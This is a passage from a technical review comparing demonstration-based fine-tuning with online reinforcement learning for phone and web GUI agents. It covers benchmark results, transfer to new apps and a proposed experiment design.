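SFT alone did poorly even with demonstrations from the same dataset, so unfamiliar apps or phrasing don't fully explain its low success. One SFT agent, asked about In-N-Out's menu, accidentally opened voice input and stayed there until it ran out of steps. Bai and colleagues found that RL reduced failures to recover from mistakes more consistently than other kinds of failure.

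The websites also changed after people recorded the demonstrations. When Bai and colleagues stopped training a successful agent and tested it over the following days, its performance gradually fell, while an agent that continued training maintained its success rate. Online RL can therefore help an agent adapt to changes that happen too late to appear in the demonstrations.

The reward can be unreliable even when practice tasks match the demonstrations. Bai and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge success and reported an average error of 2.8% compared with human judgements. *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later showed how judging errors can affect training. It compared an agent trained with rewards from AndroidWorld's own checks to one trained with rewards from Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 400 updates on easy tasks, success had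 risen by 26.2 points with the automatic checks and by 11.5 points with Gemini.

Gemini often marked failed attempts as successes. The gap between its judgments and the automatic checks grew from about 10 to 20 points during training, so RL increasingly rewarded attempts that only looked successful. These false successes could be especially harmful for a method like SoLS, which replays successful attempts and makes full updates after them.

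### New details, new tasks and new apps

To measure how well training transfers to unseen tasks, Gu and colleagues split AndroidWorld into training and test tasks. They started from UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a model fine-tuned on a large collection of GUI demonstrations, and trained it with GRPO in groups of eight attempts. They also ran the same tests with PPO. The table gives the percentage-point improvement over the starting agent after 500 updates.

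| What is new in the test | Training tasks | Test tasks | Gain with GRPO | Gain with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only details, such as names and dates | 1,149 from 78 templates | 234 from the same templates | 21.8 | 17.1 |
| Task templates, in familiar apps | 836 from 57 templates | 54 from 18 templates | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Apps and task templates | 905 from 12 apps | 48 from 5 apps | 8.3 | 8.3 |

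Gu and colleagues report gains of 26.1% on new details, 15.7% on new templates and 8.3% in new apps. These are percentage points, not relative gains. The success rate on new details rose from 23.0% to 49.1%, a relative gain of 113%. The 8.3-point gain in new apps is four more successes in 48 tasks.

The gain of 26.1 points isn't directly comparable with the other two because it comes from a longer run of 2,000 updates, which started with easy tasks and gradually added harder ones. That test also covered all 116 templates, including 38 that were left out of training because their details don't vary enough to create separate training and test tasks. After 500 updates for each group, the gains were 21.8, 15.7 and 8.3 points, so the pattern is the same but the difference is smaller.

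The figure for new apps is very uncertain because, with only 48 tasks, a difference of four tasks could easily be chance. Half the tasks come from one recipe app, Broccoli, so the result depends heavily on that app. PPO produced the same gain, but on the same tasks and from the same starting agent. The apps were new to the RL stage, but some may have been in UI-TARS's SFT data.

Some skills carry over between tasks. After learning to search for recipes containing a particular ingredient, the agent could also use search to find and delete recipes by name, a task it had never practised. This kind of transfer is more likely within a single app, where the search button stays in the same place.

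SoLS's practice and test tasks came from the same templates, so its improvement of 29.2 points is most comparable to the results on tests where only the details were new. A developer who wants an agent to work in other apps should expect a smaller gain and test the agent in apps that were not part of RL.

Brief practice in a new app can help. Gu and colleagues gave their agent eight practice tasks in each of the five new apps, followed by 50 more updates. Training a separate model for each app raised the success rate by 10.4 percentage points over the agent without this practice, and by 6.3 points over one model trained on all five apps. With 48 test tasks, these gains are only five and three more successes. The practice tasks also used the same templates as the test tasks, with different details.

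Guo and colleagues added notes to this approach. As the agent practises in a new app, another model compares its successes and failures and writes notes on useful procedures, common mistakes and ways to check that a task is done. On the same 48 test tasks, updating both the notes and the agent reached 45.0% success, compared with 37.5% for updating the agent alone. In a separate test, with different types of tasks for practice and testing, notes alone raised success from 38.6% to 48.1%, and adding RL raised it to 52.9%. Much of what the agent needed to learn about a new app could therefore be supplied as notes, without changing its weights.

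The starting agent also affects how well training transfers to new tasks. *MobileForge* (2026) describes training two models on tasks derived from AndroidWorld and testing them on MobileWorld, a different set of phone tasks. The one based on GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which already specialised in operating apps, completed 41.0% of 117 tasks. The one based on Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, transferred less well. *MobileForge* attributes the difference to how well each model could operate phone apps before this training.

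## Measuring how much the demonstration stage contributes

SFT can help an agent directly, by raising its success rate, and indirectly, by giving RL more successes to learn from. Measuring both effects takes four scores for the same base model: untuned, after SFT only, after RL only, and after SFT followed by RL. Two differences between these scores matter most:

$$\text{initial gain} = S_{\text{SFT}} - S_{\text{base}}, \qquad \text{final contribution} = S_{\text{SFT+RL}} - S_{\text{RL}}$$

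The demonstration stage's initial gain and its final contribution can differ greatly. If RL alone eventually reaches the same score as training with both stages, the final contribution is zero, however large the initial gain. If RL alone achieves nothing, the final contribution includes everything the agent learned in both stages.

Few studies report all four scores. Papoudakis and colleagues report 22.1% after SFT and 51.3% after RL, but no score for the untuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct or for RL without SFT. In their main case, SFT therefore added at most 22.1 points, and possibly far fewer.

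### Success after each stage of training

Xu and colleagues tested two base models after every stage, on both AndroidWorld and AndroidLab.

| Stage | GLM-4.1V-9B-Base, AndroidWorld | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AndroidWorld | GLM-4.1V-9B-Base, AndroidLab | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AndroidLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.7% | 27.6% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| After SFT on actions only | 48.1% | 50.2% | 42.7% | 36.9% |
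| After SFT with reasoning | 66.2% | 56.8% | 45.0% | 38.7% |
| After RL | 80.2% | 72.0% | 53.6% | 42.5% |

On AndroidWorld, SFT on actions alone accounted for 56% of the total gain for GLM and 51% for Qwen. On AndroidLab, it accounted for 75% for GLM and 83% for Qwen.

Their calendar example gives an idea of what the later stages added. The agent had to create a weekly one-hour event starting at 14:00. After each stage, it could fill in the title and basic settings. After SFT on actions only, it set the end time to 16:00 instead of 15:00 and made needless checks. After SFT with reasoning, it skipped an adjustment and got the duration wrong. Only the agent also trained with RL completed the task.

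The share of about half depends on the measure. In percentage points, GLM gained almost three times as much from SFT on actions only (40.4) as from RL (14.0). But points are harder to gain when fewer unsolved tasks remain. Measured by the percentage of remaining failures eliminated, the two stages contributed about equally. The action-only stage eliminated 44% of GLM's failures, and RL eliminated 41% of those that were left. For Qwen, the figures were 31% and 35%.

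SFT's share of the total gain also depends on how well RL works. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues trained the Qwen agent only on AndroidWorld tasks. Their full RL method raised the agent's success rate from 56.8% to 71.1%. Without the components that replayed difficult successes and gave shorter successful attempts a higher reward, training became unstable and the agent reached only 58.5%. SFT on actions only would then account for 73% of the total gain, even though the demonstrations were the same.

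Another likely cause of GLM's large initial gain is that GLM-4.1V-9B-Base is a pretrained model that its developer had not yet trained to follow instructions. Xu and colleagues also list GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a version with that further training, which completed 41.7% of AndroidWorld tasks without their demonstrations. SFT on actions alone put the base version only 6.4 points ahead of it, so a developer could have got most of the initial gain on AndroidWorld by choosing the Thinking version instead. On AndroidLab, however, the Thinking version scored 24.6%, and SFT put the base version 18.1 points ahead. The Thinking version may itself have learned from phone tasks, so the comparison doesn't measure what an agent can do without any demonstrations.

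### How familiar were the apps?

These gains would be weak evidence of improvement on new apps if the demonstrations came from the test apps, and some probably did. Of the 97,900 steps in the action-only stage, about 35,600 came from AndroidControl. The other 62,200, nearly two-thirds, came from Xu and colleagues' own collection. Their appendix doesn't list the apps in that collection, but people recorded some of the steps using AndroidLab's procedure, and the rest came from models' successful attempts in the live training environment.

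The evidence of overlap is stronger for the reasoning stage. AndroidLab has no training tasks of its own, so Xu and colleagues generated 1,103 tasks in the same apps, checked them by hand and removed any that matched test tasks. A model trained to judge success on these tasks then filtered data for the reasoning stage, which suggests that some of the agent's examples came from AndroidLab's apps.

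The initial gains of 22.6 and 40.4 points on AndroidWorld are therefore probably higher than an agent would get from demonstrations in other apps alone. *UI-S1* reports a much smaller gain for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 14.9% to 21.7%. Its demonstrations, prompt and test setup differ from Xu and colleagues', so app overlap is only one possible reason for the smaller gain.

The original *AndroidLab* experiments deliberately tested models on apps covered in their training. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from the benchmark's nine apps raised the average success rate of open text-only models from 4.6% to 21.5%, and that of models that read screenshots from 1.9% to 13.3%. Even after training on hundreds of demonstrations in the same apps, the models failed about four-fifths of the tasks. Xu and colleagues' later models did much better after SFT, but stronger base models may explain as much of the improvement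 as more data does.

### What happens when the stage is missing

*AppVLM* comes closest to testing how much demonstrations from other apps contribute to a phone agent's final performance. Its final agent learned from AndroidControl and then from successful attempts in AndroidWorld. A second version started from the pretrained model, Paligemma-3B, and was trained only on the same successful attempts.

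| Training data | AndroidWorld success | AndroidControl step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl only | 11.4% | 73.9% |
| Successful AndroidWorld attempts only | 22.4% | 29.8% |
| AndroidControl, then successful AndroidWorld attempts | 37.8% | 69.0% |

Leaving out AndroidControl reduced live success by 15.4 percentage points, which is 38 fewer successes in 246 test attempts. If the attempts are independent, the drop is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

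Training on AndroidControl added about as much when combined with training on successful AndroidWorld attempts (15.4 points) as it did alone (11.4 points, assuming the untuned model would have completed no tasks). So the agent mostly learned things from AndroidControl that it could not learn from those attempts. *AppVLM* suggests that the agent without AndroidControl never learned basic phone skills, and notes that AndroidControl is by far the larger dataset. The longer training may also have helped, regardless of what the recordings contained.

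The 15.4 points probably understate the stage's value, because the experiment removed AndroidControl only from the final model's training. The agents that collected the AndroidWorld successes had already trained on AndroidControl, so the second version never had to collect its own. Paligemma couldn't turn instructions into phone commands, so if it had started practising without SFT, it might have collected no successes. The final score would then have been close to zero, and the stage's contribution nearer 38 points.

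In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing demonstrations from training entirely. They trained text-only agents, which read each page's HTML, on tasks in five kinds of website, including a forum, an online shop and GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Automatic checks gave a reward of 1 or 0. They used 9,460 public demonstrations for SFT, then ran a version of GRPO on 647 tasks and tested the agents on 165 others.

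| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| SFT | 20.0% | 20.6% |
| SFT, then RL | 33.9% | 44.8% |

When RL started directly from Qwen2.5-3B, success fell slightly below 6.1%. SFT initially raised success by 13.9 points, but it contributed about 28 points to the final result because RL improved the model only after SFT.

A success rate of 6.1% doesn't by itself explain why RL failed. If every task had that success rate, about 40% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success. But Qwen2.5-3B's successes were unevenly spread, with none on the map tasks, for example. Wei and colleagues suspect the main problem was that the model understood web actions poorly. It often wrote incomplete actions, such as ones missing a required argument, and so rarely earned a reward.

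Constrained decoding could have prevented some of these errors without demonstrations. The experiment therefore shows that this small model needed help before RL, but it doesn't establish that the help had to include examples of what to click.

The results by website also show why a low score after SFT can be misleading. On GitLab tasks, SFT raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-3B only from 13.3% to 16.7%, but RL then raised it to 53.3%. On forum tasks, SFT raised it from 5.3% to 42.1%, and RL lowered it to 26.3%. Each site had at most a few dozen tasks, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, the GitLab result is what one would expect if SFT had taught the agent general web skills that rarely helped it complete tasks until it had practised with RL.

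A better score after SFT didn't lead to a better final agent either. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on demonstrations with long explanations written by a stronger reasoning model. This agent scored higher than the ordinary SFT agent before RL (24.5% vs. 20.0%) but lower afterwards (30.3% vs. 33.9%). They suggest that copying fixed patterns of reasoning left the agent less able to explore. The final difference is only six tasks, so it could also be due to chance.

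Vattikonda and colleagues' web experiments provide two more estimates. On unfamiliar tasks, SFT followed by RL beat RL alone by 19.8 points on MiniWoB++ and 17.3 points on WorkArena. RL alone still reached 43.5% on MiniWoB++, whose tasks are short, so the agent didn't need demonstrations to start learning.

Xu and colleagues also trained a version of their agent without SFT on action-only demonstrations, and found that including this SFT consistently improved AndroidWorld results. Both versions still trained on 23,600 demonstrated steps with reasoning, so the comparison tests whether a large set of action-only demonstrations adds anything to a smaller set with reasoning. It supports using the action-only demonstrations, but it doesn't show how the agent would perform without any demonstrations.

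Comparisons with RL alone are rare on phones, partly because the training takes so much computing. Xu and colleagues needed four machines with a terabyte of memory each to run up to 256 emulators at a time, and 100 updates took more than 25 hours. Repeating that training from a model that hardly ever succeeds would use similar resources to confirm the expected result, that it learns slowly.

### RL that starts from a general model

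Two 2026 studies clearly improved performance on phone tasks without describing a demonstration stage of their own. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 26 AndroidWorld tasks and tested it on 30 others. The two sets shared most of their apps, but the test set included four new ones.

The untuned model completed 16.7% of the test tasks. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 21.9%, and Szot and colleagues' method raised it to 36.7%. Their method changes how the agent explores:

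1. Before each action, the agent writes a short strategy that says what to do next.
2. Software samples the strategy at a high temperature and the action at a lower one, so attempts differ in their plans more than in the exact place they tap.
3. In some attempts, the agent first reads a strategy from an earlier attempt at the same task. If that strategy failed, the agent criticises it and proposes another, and if it succeeded, the agent uses it as inspiration.

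One example is a task to create a text file in the note-taking app Markor. The agent has typed the file name and must use a drop-down menu to change the extension from .md to .txt. In all 16 samples, the ordinary agent tapped the current extension, in slightly different places. With varied strategies, the taps landed on several controls, and one tap opened the menu.

A demonstration of that step would have taught the agent the same thing, probably with much less practice. The example shows that better exploration can replace some demonstrations if the model can generate the right strategy. Szot and colleagues found a limit to this in programming tasks, where a model with 600 million parameters barely improved with their method and its score stayed close to zero.

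The size of the gain on phones is uncertain because there were only 30 test tasks, of which 16.7% is five and 36.7% is eleven. Szot and colleagues trained each method three times and report a standard error of 1.3 points, but this doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

The second study, *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), used a simulated phone that runs in a web browser. Its 28 apps imitate everyday and system apps, and software can read and reset their entire state. Wu and colleagues applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, using 160 task templates for training and 256 others for testing. Training lasted only ten updates. With 12 tasks per update and eight attempts at each, that would be 960 attempts, compared with 15,000 in Papoudakis and colleagues' run.

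| Difficulty | Test templates | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 71.2% | 92.5% |
| Moderate | 73 | 12.3% | 37.7% |
| Hard | 83 | 0.6% | 11.7% |
| Very hard | 80 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| **All** | **256** | **9.4%** | **22.2%** |

This agent started only a little higher than Wei and colleagues' web agent, which started at 6.1% and failed to improve. The reward is one likely reason for the different result. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for completing parts of a task and reduced the reward for mistakes such as unwanted side effects. Eight failed attempts could therefore earn eight different rewards, and GRPO could learn from them. The model could also already complete some easier tasks, and it may have written fewer invalid actions.

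The simulator also gives developers less reason to collect demonstrations for SFT merely to save practice time, because it makes practice faster and less memory-intensive. Each simulated phone uses about 400 megabytes of memory and starts in three seconds, while Wu and colleagues measured about 4.5 gigabytes and 78 seconds for AndroidWorld's emulator.

Much of what the agent learned also worked on a real phone. On 59 tasks, success rose from 32.2% to 72.9%, nearly the same improvement as on those tasks in the simulator. These tasks came from those that at least one version of the agent could complete fairly often, so both rates are much higher than they would be on the full test.

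In one of these tasks, the agent had to post on Reddit in a community that required a label, called a flair. The untuned model kept tapping the disabled "Post" button until it ran out of steps. After RL, the agent added the missing flair and completed the task in 22 steps. Human demonstrations contain few recoveries of this kind, so the agent may learn this skill better through RL than from demonstrations.

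However, RL left most of the test unsolved. On 189 of the 256 templates, both versions of the agent succeeded at most once in four attempts. Demonstrations might have helped with those tasks, but neither Wu and colleagues nor Szot and colleagues compared their agent with one that had been through SFT first. Both studies show that RL can improve some general models without a separate demonstration stage, but not whether adding one would have produced better agents.

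### Newer general models and older fine-tuned ones

The case for SFT as a first step was stronger when general models could barely operate a phone. Lim and colleagues gave several general models the same AndroidWorld tests as UI-TARS-7B-SFT, an earlier model fine-tuned on a large collection of GUI demonstrations.

| Model | Type | Standard emulator | Docker container |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | Fine-tuned for GUIs | 25.0% | 26.7% |
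| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | General | 32.8% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | General | 47.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | General | 48.3% | 54.3% |

The 2-billion-parameter model did at least as well as the much larger fine-tuned one, though the difference could be due to chance. The 4-billion-parameter model did far better. AppVLM-base and the SFT agent from Papoudakis et al. also scored well below the two larger Qwen models, and the gap is too large to be explained by the harder task subsets they were tested on.

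Demonstrations may still be useful, because the company that released a general model may have already trained it on GUI demonstrations, in which case developers who download it don't have to repeat the stage. The models being compared also differ in architecture, pretraining data and release date, as well as in their exposure to demonstrations.

A good score in one environment also does not guarantee a good starting point for RL in another. Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct completed 44% to 47% of AndroidWorld tasks in Lim and colleagues' tests but only 9.4% of Wu and colleagues' MobileGym tasks. This gives RL plenty of successes to reinforce on AndroidWorld but very few in MobileGym beyond the easier tasks. The same model could therefore need no demonstrations for one set of tasks and benefit from them on another.

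### Could SFT make a strong model worse?

In principle, SFT could make a capable model worse, because it trains the model to copy the demonstrator even where the model's own choice would have worked better. If a weak model learns from AndroidControl to wait after opening an app, the wasted step matters less than learning to open the app at all. A model that already completes half of the tasks has less to learn from the demonstrations, and copying them could replace more behavior that already works.

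Reasoning is one such habit. If a model normally thinks before it acts, training it on bare actions may teach it to stop thinking, which could greatly lower its success rate. In Wei and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o4-mini completed 36.9% of web tasks when the prompt asked for explicit thinking and 15.9% when it didn't. But reasoning doesn't help every model. In Lim and colleagues' Docker tests, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct completed 54.3% of AndroidWorld tasks, while the version trained to reason at length completed only 36.2%. Without testing a model on live tasks, a developer can't know whether SFT on actions alone will hurt it.

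Success has risen when researchers have fine-tuned fairly capable models on well-matched demonstrations, as in Zhang and colleagues' work and the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*. Both sets of demonstrations were probably better suited to their target tasks than AndroidControl is to AndroidWorld. These results show that SFT can still help a capable model, but not that demonstrations recorded in other apps would.

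SFT could also make the agent's attempts too similar, a harm that appears only during RL. Wei and colleagues' agent with long explanations fits this pattern, although the evidence is weak. Testing average success before RL could miss this harm, which is another reason to measure pass@$k$ too.

### The studies side by side

In the table, "initial" means the change from the base model to the agent after SFT. "Final" compares the results of RL, or of training on successful attempts, without and with the demonstration stage.

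| Study | Base model | Demonstrations | App overlap with the test | Result | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GLM-4.1V-9B-Base | 97,900 steps without reasoning | Probably some | Initial: 7.7% to 48.1% | The base model had not learned to follow instructions |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The same | Probably some | Initial: 27.6% to 50.2% | Mixed sources of data; no score for RL alone |
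| *AndroidLab* | Open models, text-only and with images | 726 demonstrations | Complete | Initial: 4.6% to 21.5% (text), 1.9% to 13.3% (images) | Says little about new apps |
| Papoudakis and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AndroidControl | Almost none | 22.1% after SFT | No score for the base model or RL alone |
| *AppVLM* | Paligemma-3B | AndroidControl | Almost none | Final: 22.4% to 37.8% | Agents trained on AndroidControl collected the AndroidWorld data |
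| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 9,460 web demonstrations | Probably the same websites | Initial: 6.1% to 20.0%. Final: about 6% to 33.9% | Invalid actions may explain why RL alone failed |
| Vattikonda and colleagues | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Successful attempts by a larger model | Same web environments | Final: 43.5% to 63.3% and 11.5% to 28.8% | The larger model could already do many of the tasks |
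| Szot and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None described | Not applicable | RL alone: 16.7% to 36.7% | No version with SFT; 30 test tasks |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | None described | Not applicable | RL alone: 9.4% to 22.2% | No version with SFT; partial credit for failed attempts |

The final contributions range from about 15 to 28 points, all for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only the *AppVLM* figure involves a phone agent with demonstrations from other apps, and it is the most likely to be too low. The table has no estimate for newer models such as Qwen3-VL.

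### A comparison that would isolate the effect

The missing experiment would start several agents from one base model and give them the same prompt, action format, practice tasks and RL method. Only their preparation would differ:

- **No SFT.** The agent goes straight to RL.
- **Format only.** The agent first trains on valid actions that the base model itself wrote for AndroidControl's screens, whether or not they match the recordings.
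- **AndroidControl.** The agent first trains on the recorded actions for the same screens.

The second agent would learn to write actions reliably but would get no new information about what to tap. If it ended up as good as the third, the recorded choices would have added nothing beyond the format. The second and third agents should train for the same number of updates, to rule out longer training as an explanation for any difference between them.

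All three agents need a live test before RL and regular tests during it, including tasks in apps that none of them practised in. The first agent should also keep training after the others stop. If it catches up after twice as many attempts, the demonstrations saved practice time but didn't make the final agent better. If it levels off at a lower score, the demonstrations improved the final agent in a way that practice alone didn't.

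Each agent should collect its own practice data from the beginning, a step missing from *AppVLM*'s comparison. Repeating the experiment with a weaker and a stronger base model, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, would also be useful because SFT could help one a lot and hurt the other.

Each agent needs more than one training run because RL results can vary between runs. If final scores have a standard deviation of 4 points across runs, three runs per agent would give the difference between two agents a standard error of about 3.3 points. That is precise enough to detect an effect as large as *AppVLM*'s 15.4 points, but not one of 5 points. Nine runs of the length that Papoudakis and colleagues used would take roughly 250 to 315 hours on eight emulators, or about two weeks for each base model, not counting any extra practice for the first agent. Lightweight simulators such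 as MobileGym could shorten that considerably.
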